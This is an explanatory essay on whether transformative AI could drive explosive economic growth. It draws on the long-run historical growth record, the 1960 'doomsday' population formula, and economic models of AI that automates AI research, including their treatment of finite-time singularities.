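# Could transformative AI make technological progress far steeper, and what would the world be like in a century?

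## What transformative AI and steeper progress mean

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Some economists and AI researchers think such AI would make technological progress far faster than ever before, because machines able to do most human work could also do the research that produces better machines. Others expect scarce inputs, physical limits, regulation or slow adoption to keep growth near its present pace. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, and much of the disagreement is over whether that rate can rise much higher, and for how long.

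### Transformative AI, human-level AI and superintelligence

The definition comes from Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has since become Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) gives the comparison with the two revolutions as a rough sketch, then lists three more concrete ways for AI to qualify, any one of which is enough. AI systems might be able to do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that causes a transition on that scale. They might be able to do the work that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs, or more than half of world wages, at about the cost of employing people. Or an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might itself be the main cause of such a transition.

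Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, whereas "human-level AI" and "superintelligence" describe what a system can do. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for a system that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. It reserves "superintelligence" for one that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every field. To meet that standard, a system must beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

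How much an AI changes the world does not always match how broad its abilities are. AI that reads the scientific literature, forms hypotheses and designs experiments might speed up science enormously while lacking many ordinary human abilities, and Karnofsky chose the term "transformative AI" partly to include such cases. Genewein and colleagues leave open the opposite possibility, that AGI might arrive and matter about as much as the internet or the smartphone.

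People can easily underrate the comparison with the industrial revolution. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complained that most people who encountered the definition thought it meant something like the "fourth industrial revolution" of business conferences. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

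Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, found that "transformative" was used for changes of very different sizes, and proposed three levels. At the first level, nuclear weapons changed war irreversibly but had a narrow range of uses. At the second, electricity spread through whole economies but, in their view, did not by itself change the nature of civilisation as farming had. Below, "transformative" refers only to the third level, change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

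Forecasters often quantify transformative AI, usually as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field. This measure is convenient but narrows the idea, because a surveillance technology that kept one government in power for centuries could transform the world without raising growth.

### Growth rates and the shapes of curves

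The tenfold acceleration is called explosive growth, which Davidson (2021) defined in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* as 30% annual growth in gross world product. Here, the term also covers faster growth. Gross world product is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. It equals population multiplied by average income, so it can double because the population doubles, because average income doubles, or through a combination of the two.

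Differences in growth rates compound over long periods, because each year's increase enlarges the base for the next. At 2% a year, output doubles every 35 years and grows about 7-fold in a century. At 3%, it grows about 19-fold. No one expects 30% growth to last a century, but if it did, output would double every 2.6 years, or 38 times in all, and end up about 250 billion times as large. Shared among today's eight billion or so people, that would give each person some thirty times what the whole world now produces in a year.

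Over a decade, though, 30% annual growth would multiply output about 14-fold, roughly as much as a century of growth at recent rates. Davidson illustrates this pace with the electrification of factories and homes, which took Britain and the United States from about 1880 to 1950. At ten times the speed, it would have taken seven years.

Exponential growth, or growth at a constant percentage, is only one of the patterns of growth being considered. The table shows four quantities that each start at 100 and gain 10 in the first year.

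| Shape | How it grows | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Adds 10 every year, so the percentage falls | 110 | 150 | 200 | 300 |
| Exponential | 10% every year | 110 | 161 | 259 | 673 |
| Super-exponential, without a vertical line | 10%, then 11%, then 12%, and so on | 110 | 176 | 386 | 3,445 |
| Towards a finite-time singularity | 10% at first, 20% in year 6, 100% in year 10 | 110 | 183 | 1,100 | No value: the curve is vertical at year 11 |

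Each value in the last row is 1,100 divided by the number of years left until year 11. As the years left approach zero, the value grows without limit, so the formula has what is called a finite-time singularity at year 11. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) doubts that anyone in the field believes a real quantity would follow the curve all the way up. The usual view is that something the model omits takes over before that date. The formula may still describe a long stretch of the climb well, just as an exponential describes a population's early growth well, before overcrowding sets in.

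A growth rate can rise every year forever while the quantity stays finite on every date, as the third row shows, though people often take a rising rate as a sign that the curve is heading for a vertical line. Ord gives the example of a measure of AI capability that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, which is very fast but leads to no singularity. These growth patterns are also hard to tell apart from a short record. After five years the three faster quantities in the table are 161, 176 and 183, and nobody could confidently say which was which from data as rough as most measures of AI or of ancient economies.

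The shape of a chart is even weaker evidence that growth has sped up. Suppose output grows at exactly 2% a year for 500 years and is plotted on an ordinary scale. The first three centuries take up the lowest 2% of the chart's height, and the final century takes up 86%. The line looks almost flat for centuries and then shoots up, though the growth rate never changed. A chart drawn 200 years earlier would have shown the same steep rise at its right-hand edge. Portland State University's *J curve*, a teaching page, warns that the dramatic rise in "hockey stick" graphs of human population may be real and very important, but is not evidence that the growth rate recently went up.

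Curves that really do accelerate can mislead in a related way, by seeming to take off at a particular moment. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) magnifies the apparent take-off in a hyperbolic curve (the shape in the table's last row) and shows that the curve only steepens gradually.

A better test is to divide each value by the one before. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 rise by larger and larger amounts, but the factors between them fall from 4 to 2.25 to 1.78, so the squares grow more slowly than an exponential, as MathBench's *Do ALL curves get "unbent" by taking the log?* explains. Rising factors mean faster-than-exponential growth. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, growth at a constant percentage gives a straight line, and only a rising percentage bends it upwards. So the question about AI is whether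 the percentage rate will rise. It has risen before, since gross world product once took thousands of years to double.

### AI progress, technology and economic output

People who speak of accelerating progress may mean progress in AI, in technology generally, or in economic output, and they often treat evidence about one as evidence about another.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", the computing power available for AI after allowing for better algorithms, has grown roughly tenfold a year over the past decade, while world output has grown by a few per cent a year. They multiply three trends: computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about 3-fold. But effective compute is an input, and how fast the resulting abilities grow depends heavily on how they are measured. Ord gives the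 example of chess programs, which have improved along a roughly straight line in Elo points, the standard rating. Because the Elo scale is logarithmic, the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

Technology includes medicine, materials, farming and many other fields where an idea may have to wait for a trial or a factory. Some fields could advance rapidly while others make no progress. Davidson allows that fundamental physics might advance no faster than today even during explosive growth. New technology can also spread widely long before it noticeably raises output. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that general-purpose technologies such as electricity tend to raise productivity noticeably only after many complementary inventions.

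Economic output could accelerate with little new science. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review by a research group that studies AI trends, notes that labour is probably the only key input that an economy cannot quickly increase by spending more. A firm can buy more machines, but the supply of people grows slowly. If AI systems could do workers' jobs and were cheap to run, the workforce could expand at double-digit rates, and output might grow very fast even if the AI systems made no discoveries.

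The best AI systems would not have to keep improving for steeper progress to begin. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a workload that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a thousand dollars in ten years.

### The argument in five steps

The case for a great acceleration nevertheless rests mainly on AI's potential to speed up research. Its classic statement is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in which the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would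 be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

Good was wrong about the timing, since he thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. He also didn't discuss in the passage how much harder each improvement might be than the last, or how long each round of design would take. The modern argument has to address both questions, and it has five steps.

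1. **AI can do research.** This has to mean nearly all of the work. For explosive growth, Davidson requires AI that could replace people in most jobs, cutting-edge science, new businesses and the running of factories included. An essential task that only humans can do may hold back everything else.
2. **More research labour means faster progress.** Computers can run many copies of a capable system, so the number of "researchers" could grow as fast as the supply of chips. But a tenfold workforce need not make ten times the discoveries, because researchers duplicate one another's work and tend to find the easier ideas first.
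3. **The gains feed back.** Better AI supplies more and better research labour, which produces better AI. Davidson compares this with an older loop, in which new ideas fed more people and more people had more ideas.
4. **Bottlenecks and limits do not bind soon.** Every growth process meets a limit eventually, so what matters is how much room is left. Epoch AI reckons that energy use could expand 1,000-fold and urban land about 100-fold. Its authors take unautomated work more seriously: if people still had to do a quarter of all tasks, and the other tasks depended closely on those, that could be enough to prevent explosive growth.
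5. **No catastrophe intervenes.** A disaster could stop the process or send it somewhere else, and the disaster might come from the AI itself. Good's proviso about docility belongs here.

Growth can stay above 3% even if one step fails. If AI does research well but the gains do not feed back, progress speeds up once and then continues at the new pace. Ord describes a version in which each year brings ten years' worth of AI progress at the old human rate, while the curve keeps its basic shape, and he considers even that dangerous.

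The steps also affect each other. A faster loop at step 3 leaves less time for safety research and for society to respond, which makes step 5 less secure. If developers react by keeping people in charge of many decisions, those people become a bottleneck at step 4.

Because the argument needs every step, moderate doubts add up. In 2021, Davidson estimated a more than 30% chance that human-level AI would come early enough for explosive growth this century, and a more than one-in-three chance that explosive growth would follow if it did. Multiplying the two gives his overall figure of at least 10%. Epoch AI's review arrived at roughly even odds. AI's progress since 2021 bears mostly on Davidson's first number and much less on the second, which depends on steps 2 to 5.

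By late 2026 the first step was well under way. Genewein and colleagues' list of the year's results includes a proof from OpenAI about solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch of AI runs, many in a form a computer can check.

AI also does much of the work of building AI. The developer Anthropic rates its own research and engineering tasks on a six-level scale of automation. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or did large parts under close direction in more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

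In its risk report of the same month, Anthropic said that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). AI can evidently take part in nearly all of a laboratory's work without doubling the speed of that work, so the second step needs its own evidence.

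## The long-run record of growth

Economists can use the whole of human history to test the idea that more researchers bring faster progress. A larger population contains more potential inventors, so growth should have sped up as the population grew. On the whole, it did. Growth was extremely slow for thousands of years and then sped up. In the richest countries, the growth rate has been roughly steady for more than a century.

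### Ten thousand years of estimates

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) puts the world's population at about 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1, 425 million in 1500 and 1.6 billion in 1900, using figures mainly from an atlas of population history. Over the ten thousand years before the year 1, the population grew by an average of 0.04% a year, taking almost 1,900 years to double. Growth averaged 0.07% a year from then until 1600 and reached 2% in the 1960s.

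Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so total output rose and fell mostly with population. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, built a series for gross world product that runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC to $73.6 trillion in 2019. The starting value is 4 million people multiplied by $400 a year, a conventional figure for bare subsistence in 1990 dollars.

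Output doubled faster and faster until recently. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post that uses estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong, gives 1,000 years for the first doubling after the year 0, then about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, with the last of these ending in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that more than 20. Growth has been steady for longer at the technological frontier, meaning in countries that cannot grow by copying richer ones. American income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820.

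### More people, more ideas, more food

Kremer explained the acceleration by combining two old ideas. Thomas Malthus held that population grows until the food supply can support no more people, so technology determines how many people can live. The economist Simon Kuznets held that more people means more inventors. *1960* (2019), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, illustrates the first idea with an island whose coconuts feed 100 people. The population stays at 100 until somebody finds a better way to farm coconut trees. If the island can then feed 200, twice as many people can think of the next improvement, and everyone can use it because copying an idea doesn't use it up.

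In Kremer's simplest model, each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. Since technology determines the size of the population, the population's growth rate is also proportional to its size. Each time the population doubles, its growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes half as long. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500, the next 250, and all the later doublings together take only another 1,000 years. The model's population therefore becomes infinite in a finite time, which is called a finite-time singularity.

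Kremer tested this on 37 periods between 1,000,000 BC and 1990. Population growth was about 0.52 percentage points faster for each extra billion people. If population had no effect on technology, that figure should have been near zero. This relationship predicts growth of 0.85% a year for 1900, compared with an estimated 0.83%, and 0.22% for 1500, compared with an estimated 0.25%. Excluding data from before 200 BC changed the results little, and other scholars' population figures gave the same pattern.

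Kremer's calculations suggest that technology did not simply speed up by itself, with population following. To match the older record without any help from population, technology's growth rate would have to rise so steeply with its level that the doubling of technology after the Second World War would have raised the growth rate eightfold. Nothing close to that increase occurred.

He also found something close to a natural experiment. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. Larger regions began with more people, so the model predicts they would advance faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology and about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, with 0.36 people per square kilometre. Australia, populated by hunter-gatherers,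 had 0.03. The Tasmanians lacked the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

If population had no effect, the four inhabited regions would still fall into this order by chance one time in 24. That is suggestive, but there are only four regions, and they also differed in climate, crops and animals. The comparison supports the direction of the effect much better than its size, because the model did worse on amounts than on ranks. When Kremer set it to reproduce the Old World's density, it predicted about a sixth of the estimated density in the Americas.

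### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

Three decades before Kremer, Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, had fitted an accelerating curve to world population and followed it to its end. The three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. They collected 24 population estimates from the time of Christ to 1958 and found that one short formula matched them with a typical error of 7%:

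population = 179 billion ÷ (years left until doomsday)^0.99

The best fit in "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" had the human population becoming infinite in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. The exact day was presumably a joke, but the reasoning was serious enough. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete, so crowding slows their population growth, but people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming nature. By the paper's calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

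The table compares their formula with the population estimates of Kremer and, for 1998, of DeLong (1998).

| Year | Formula | Estimated population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 million | 170 million |
| 1000 | 187 million | 265 million |
| 1500 | 362 million | 425 million |
| 1900 | 1.5 billion | 1.6 billion |
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 1998 | 6.4 billion | 6 billion |
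| November 2025 | 179 billion | about 8 billion |

For more than thirty years after publication, the forecast looked good. In 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms observed in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the forecast date. It fell behind the curve shortly before 2000. In October 2026 Li, Gao and colleagues noted in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that the date was a month away and the population was still finite, but that the same kind of curve had returned as a hypothesis about software. The date has now passed, and about eight billion people are alive.

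The formula's failure could have been seen in the growth rate about twenty years before it appeared in the total population. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The formula requires the rate to keep rising, from 1.7% in 1970 to 2.1% in 1980 and 2.7% in 1990. Actual growth dropped below the required rate in the mid-1970s, but the population was by then so far above the formula's curve that it stayed above it for two more decades.

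Von Foerster and colleagues were right that growth had been accelerating and that food production would keep up. But they wrongly assumed that people would keep having as many children after becoming richer and more capable. Women had an average of 5.0 births in the early 1950s and 2.5 in the late 2010s. Von Foerster's group had urged the world to halve the birth rate, and suggested that this would take an extraordinary effort of social control.

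In Kremer's full model, rising incomes eventually break the loop. Population can grow only so fast, so once technology improves quickly enough, output outgrows population and income per person rises. In poor societies, extra income means more surviving children. Above a certain income, it means fewer, because parents' time becomes more valuable and education matters more. Demographers call the shift from many births and early deaths to few births and long lives the demographic transition. The acceleration thus ended without famine or collapse, because it had raised incomes enough to lower birth rates.

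More output no longer led to more people. Technology could still advance, but if ideas get harder to find, it advances steadily only while the number of researchers grows. AI that could do research might supply the additional researchers, which is why economists who model AI have returned to the same loop.

### Separate eras or one accelerating curve

Output can accelerate even as birth rates fall, because a society can put its gains into machines and research instead of children. Studies of output differ on whether past acceleration followed one continuous curve or came in a few jumps. Growth has been steady since 1900, which would be an odd pause in a continuous acceleration but is what one would expect between jumps.

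Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, argued that growth jumped to a faster constant rate with each new era. He took DeLong's estimates of world output, replaced the oldest with newer ones reaching back to two million BC, and fitted a model with three eras. In the model, each new era begins as a small, fast-growing sector of the old economy and noticeably affects total output only once it is large. Output doubled about every 224,000 years in the hunting era and every 900 years in the farming era. The fitted doubling time for industry is 6.3 years, but the transition is so gradual that output was still taking about 15 years to double. The model's average error was 1.7%, compared with 10% for a single hyperbola, which would have reached infinity in 2004. Some of this improvement was inevitable because the three-era model has more adjustable parameters.

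Each era grew more than a hundred times faster than the last. Hanson calculated that if a fourth era brought a similar jump, world output would double every one to two and a half weeks. The final version of the paper, Hanson (2000), put the doubling time in days. His preferred model dated the jump anywhere from 1976 to 2120, depending on which past era he used as a guide and what he assumed would repeat. In *The Great Cycle Rule* he added that past transitions took much less than one doubling time of the old era, which today would mean a transition of well under fifteen years.

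The model's record on known data is mixed. Fitted only to figures up to 1900, the preferred version predicted that output would rise 22-fold over the twentieth century, but it rose 37-fold. Since then, the model has overestimated growth. Its equation implies that world output would be growing by 5% to 6% a year by 2020, which it puts at the midpoint of the change to industry. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of 3.7% a year.

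Roodman tested the case for a single curve more strictly, using a model in which random shocks, such as plagues and lucky inventions, affect everything that comes after them (*Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman, 2020). Without shocks, the growth rate in the model is proportional to output raised to a power, B. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, and output becomes infinite at some date. Roodman estimated B at 0.55 from data since 10,000 BC, which means that doubling output raises the growth rate by almost half.

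He then ran 10,000 simulated histories forward from 10,000 BC. Some took off by 3000 BC and others had not by AD 5000, but actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. When he started from 2019 instead, the median date of explosion was 2047, with a margin of 16 years either way. Other choices of data moved the median to 2041 or 2060. In the model, the chance of no explosion at all was about 1 in 10^69, but neither this figure nor the 16-year margin allows for the possibility that the equation is wrong.

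There are signs that Roodman's model does not fully fit the record. He checked how well the model, given only the data up to each date, would have predicted the next figure. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions each time, so the industrial revolution was more than ordinary variation around the trend. All four figures since 1990 were low. The model also does badly when its growth rates are compared with actual ones, a check that would have exposed the doomsday formula's error in the 1970s. A smooth curve that becomes vertical in 2047 has the world economy growing at about 6.5% in 2019 and 9% in 2026, roughly two and three times the real rate.

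Roodman conceded in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, a critique by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, that growth may accelerate in episodes. He put significant weight on the possibility that those episodes are all in the past. He also pointed out that Hanson's version ends in a singularity too if new eras keep coming, each a hundred times faster than the last.

### What the record can support

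Ancient data are poor. Roodman uses error margins of 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. But random errors should hide the acceleration more than create it, as Kremer argues, because an estimate that is too low makes a small population look as if it then grew too fast. The broad acceleration also holds whatever the exact figures, because early growth must have been far slower than growth is now. If 4 million people in 10,000 BC had grown in number by even 0.1% a year, there would have been almost 90 billion by the year 1.

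The shape of the acceleration is much less certain. Kremer's main source gives a world population of 170 million in the year 1, but his appendix includes another scholar's range with a midpoint of 300 million. With the higher figure, population grew about 0.04% a year both in the ten thousand years before that date and in the fifteen centuries after it. The early acceleration disappears, and the record looks more like a long period of slow, steady growth followed by the industrial revolution. Estimates of ancient output cannot resolve this, because they are largely population estimates multiplied by a guess about income per person.

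Another weakness is the small number of transitions. The shifts to farming and industry are only two cases. Hanson's forecast of the next era's speed uses a third, the step from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human hunting bands, which is hardly the same kind of event. Two or three cases can show that jumps happen, but they are very weak evidence of when the next one will come or how large it will be.

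The steadiness of modern growth is the most serious objection, because modern data are more reliable than older data. Some recent work even finds signs of slowing. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) studied total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital. They found that across countries and periods it rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage, so its growth rate gradually falls.

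Roodman argues that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If it doubles all four, output quadruples, because it has twice as much labour, capital and skills, and better technology makes them twice as productive. Four times the output allows additions four times as large, so each of the four goes from 2 to 6 and output goes from 4 to 36. Standard models avoid this by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model, which builds in the steady growth they are supposed to explain. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income per person kept growing at much the same pace, so steady population growth, though a natural explanation, doesn't seem to be the cause.

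The argument shows that acceleration is possible, but not that it is likely. It depends on output feeding back into every input, including labour, and the demographic transition ended the feedback into labour. Roodman also found that the same instability can lead to decline. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse.

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy concludes that 120 years of steady growth are too few to rule out another increase in the growth rate, and the evidence supports this modest conclusion. By 1700, on these estimates, the world economy had never sustained growth of even 0.5% a year for a century. Anyone who had treated that as a law would soon have been wrong, and we have no better reason to treat growth of 2% or 3% as one. But people did the inventing in every past acceleration, so the historical record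 cannot show whether AI would raise the rate.

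## Models of AI that speeds up AI research

In models of automated AI research, software takes the place of people and restores the loop between population and ideas that falling birth rates broke. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI systems add to the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and how the larger workforce then produces better AI systems. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

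The AI research workforce could be very large. Language models read and write fragments of words called tokens, and Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion of them a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on work that would take a human researcher a day, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million human researchers. Allowing for error, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands that leading developers employ. The estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

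Replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI researchers might greatly speed up progress, but only once. For progress to keep accelerating, the research workforce has to grow fast enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

### The equation for ideas

Most of these models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In terms of growth rates, it is:

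growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate that the same number of researchers can achieve.

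With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore keeps slowing down. If their number increases by 10% a year, technology's growth rate settles at 10% times λ/β. This ratio is the returns to research effort, r. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes r as the number of times output doubles when the total research effort so far doubles.

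Now suppose that AI does all the research. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that when A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many equally good AI researchers. The research workforce is then L = C × A, where C is the computing power available to run it. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

If C stays fixed, the outcome depends on r, which is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. If r is above 1, every improvement in software raises the growth rate. If r equals 1, growth continues at a constant rate. If r is below 1, progress slows even though AI does all the research.

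A numerical example shows why the threshold is at 1. Suppose r is 1.4, so that 10% annual growth in the AI workforce can sustain 14% growth in software. The AI workforce grows as fast as the software, so its growth also rises to 14%, which can sustain 19.6% software growth, and so on. If r is 0.7, growth instead falls from 10% to 7% to 4.9%.

Ord defines r differently, as the exponent on A in his equation for the amount, rather than the percentage, added to A each year. This exponent equals 1 + λ − β. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, but if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, the r used here is 2 and Ord's is 1.3.

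He also points out that this kind of model describes an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, more than one of intelligence, because the AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer. Since they could also work on making themselves cleverer, he treats the model as something of a lower bound.

### An illustration with numbers

Chan and colleagues illustrate the model with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages for three fields of AI research that make r about 1.39. Software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, and each doubling raises its growth rate by 31%, because 2^0.39 is about 1.31. With these values, software efficiency in the model becomes infinite after about 17 months. Li and colleagues calculate 16.65 months.

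The pace at any moment is the starting pace divided by the fraction of the 17 months still left. So it doubles by the halfway point and reaches ten times the starting pace after nine-tenths of the time.

| Month | Share of the time gone | Pace of progress | Software efficiency | Current doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1× | 1× | 4.5 months |
| 8.3 | 50% | 2× | 6× | 10 weeks |
| 15.0 | 90% | 10× | 370× | 2 weeks |
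| 16.5 | 99% | 100× | 130,000× | 1.4 days |
| 16.65 | 100% | Infinite | Infinite | Zero |

Chan and colleagues also get 17 months, but for the tenfold pace. They assume the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months, whereas in the table it takes 3.9 months because the pace rises from the first day. By their calculation, the model reaches infinity after 19 months.

These results illustrate how the model behaves and are not a forecast. The model assumes that AI already does all AI research, that nothing else is in short supply, and that r never falls. It also uses an unusual value of λ, above 1, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Models of this kind usually assume that duplicated work keeps λ at 1 or below. If λ were 1 and β were lowered to keep r the same, the date would move from 17 to 23 months away. If β stayed at 1.01 and r were 1.1, the date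 would be more than five years away, and if r were 0.9, it would never come.

Another simplification has the opposite effect. The example starts at today's pace, although suddenly switching from thousands of human researchers to millions of AI ones would presumably raise the pace immediately.

### Why the curve need not become vertical

Ord argues that the vertical line comes largely from the form of the equation. In the standard model with r above 1, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by a fixed percentage. If each doubling instead added a fixed amount, growth would be super-exponential but never vertical. This might happen if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of colleagues. Such cases are rare in a model where progress is perfectly smooth.

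Models of AI that speeds up AI research give less extreme results once they allow for the time each improvement takes. AI progress comes in rounds, because researchers must design, train and deploy a system before it can help build its successor. Ord compares this with the howl of a microphone placed too close to a speaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. For AI, each step may last months or years.

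Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If it has a minimum, only a finite number of rounds can take place before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite too, however large the gains. A vertical curve requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, which Ord calls the Zeno condition, after the ancient paradoxes about infinitely many steps.

For the curve of progress to become vertical, rounds of AI research have to shorten fast enough that their total length is finite. If they last 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, halving each time, all the rounds together take 24 months. Even small and shrinking gains per round would then make the curve vertical, provided that their total had no ceiling. If the rounds instead last 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, so that the hundredth takes 12/100 of a month, the first hundred take just over five years and the total keeps growing without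 limit. The curve could not then become vertical, however large the gain per round.

A 1985 example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff meets the condition. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over improving them. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... = 4, speed would become infinite after four years.

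Each doubling in real chips has required more and more researchers and money, and factories need time to make a new generation. If no doubling could take less than three months, Solomonoff's sequence would reach that minimum after 42 months. Speed would then grow exponentially, doubling every three months, or rising 16-fold a year, instead of doubling at ever shorter intervals.

Ord expects something similar for AI, in four phases:

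- **Human speed.** People do the research and AI improves exponentially, as it has until recently.
- **Speeding up.** AI takes over more of the work and shortens the rounds, so the growth rate itself rises.
- **Machine speed.** The rounds reach their minimum length, and growth continues at a much higher but constant rate.
- **Saturation.** AI approaches a ceiling and progress levels off. The ceiling might be the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, or it might come from a lack of training data, far below any limit on intelligence itself.

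The minimum time needed to make an improvement varies widely across AI research. In Ord's examples, it is seconds for redesigning the software that surrounds a model, months for developing a better way to train one, and decades for building a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. The fastest loops probably can't keep producing gains on their own. An AI system might improve its surrounding software a few times, but the gains would soon run out if the model stayed the same.

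The constant rate in the machine-speed phase also depends on the assumption that each round improves AI by the same percentage, which Li and colleagues drop. They keep the standard model but add a fixed delay before an improvement reaches the AI workforce, and prove that any delay, however short, removes the vertical line. Growth can still accelerate, because a larger workforce achieves more in each round. With r at 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that had improved a thousandfold would have improved a millionfold 6.4 months later, and a trillionfold after another 6.4 months.

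An explosion can still be extreme in a model without a mathematical singularity. In practice, how short the rounds can get and how much room for improvement remains matter more than whether the curve becomes vertical.

Even if a measure of AI did become infinite, that would not have to mean anything extraordinary. If a program goes from failing once in 100 tasks to once in 1,000 and then never, the average number of tasks between failures becomes infinite, while the success rate rises from 99% to 100%. Ord gives the same warning about the "time horizon" published by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. The time horizon could become infinite for the kinds of task METR tests while the system still lacked other human abilities.

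### How uncertain the date stays

The smooth model gives a single date, but discoveries come irregularly. Li and colleagues model improvements as arriving at random, at an average rate that rises with the level of AI. Whether the model explodes still depends only on whether r is above 1, but the date of the explosion can vary widely even if every number in the model is known exactly.

The timing of the explosion varies more when each improvement is larger. If each raises software efficiency by 1%, luck averages out, and nine times in ten the explosion comes after 15.5 to 17.9 months. That range widens to 9.7 to 31.9 months if each improvement doubles efficiency, and to 7 to 57 months if each multiplies it by ten.

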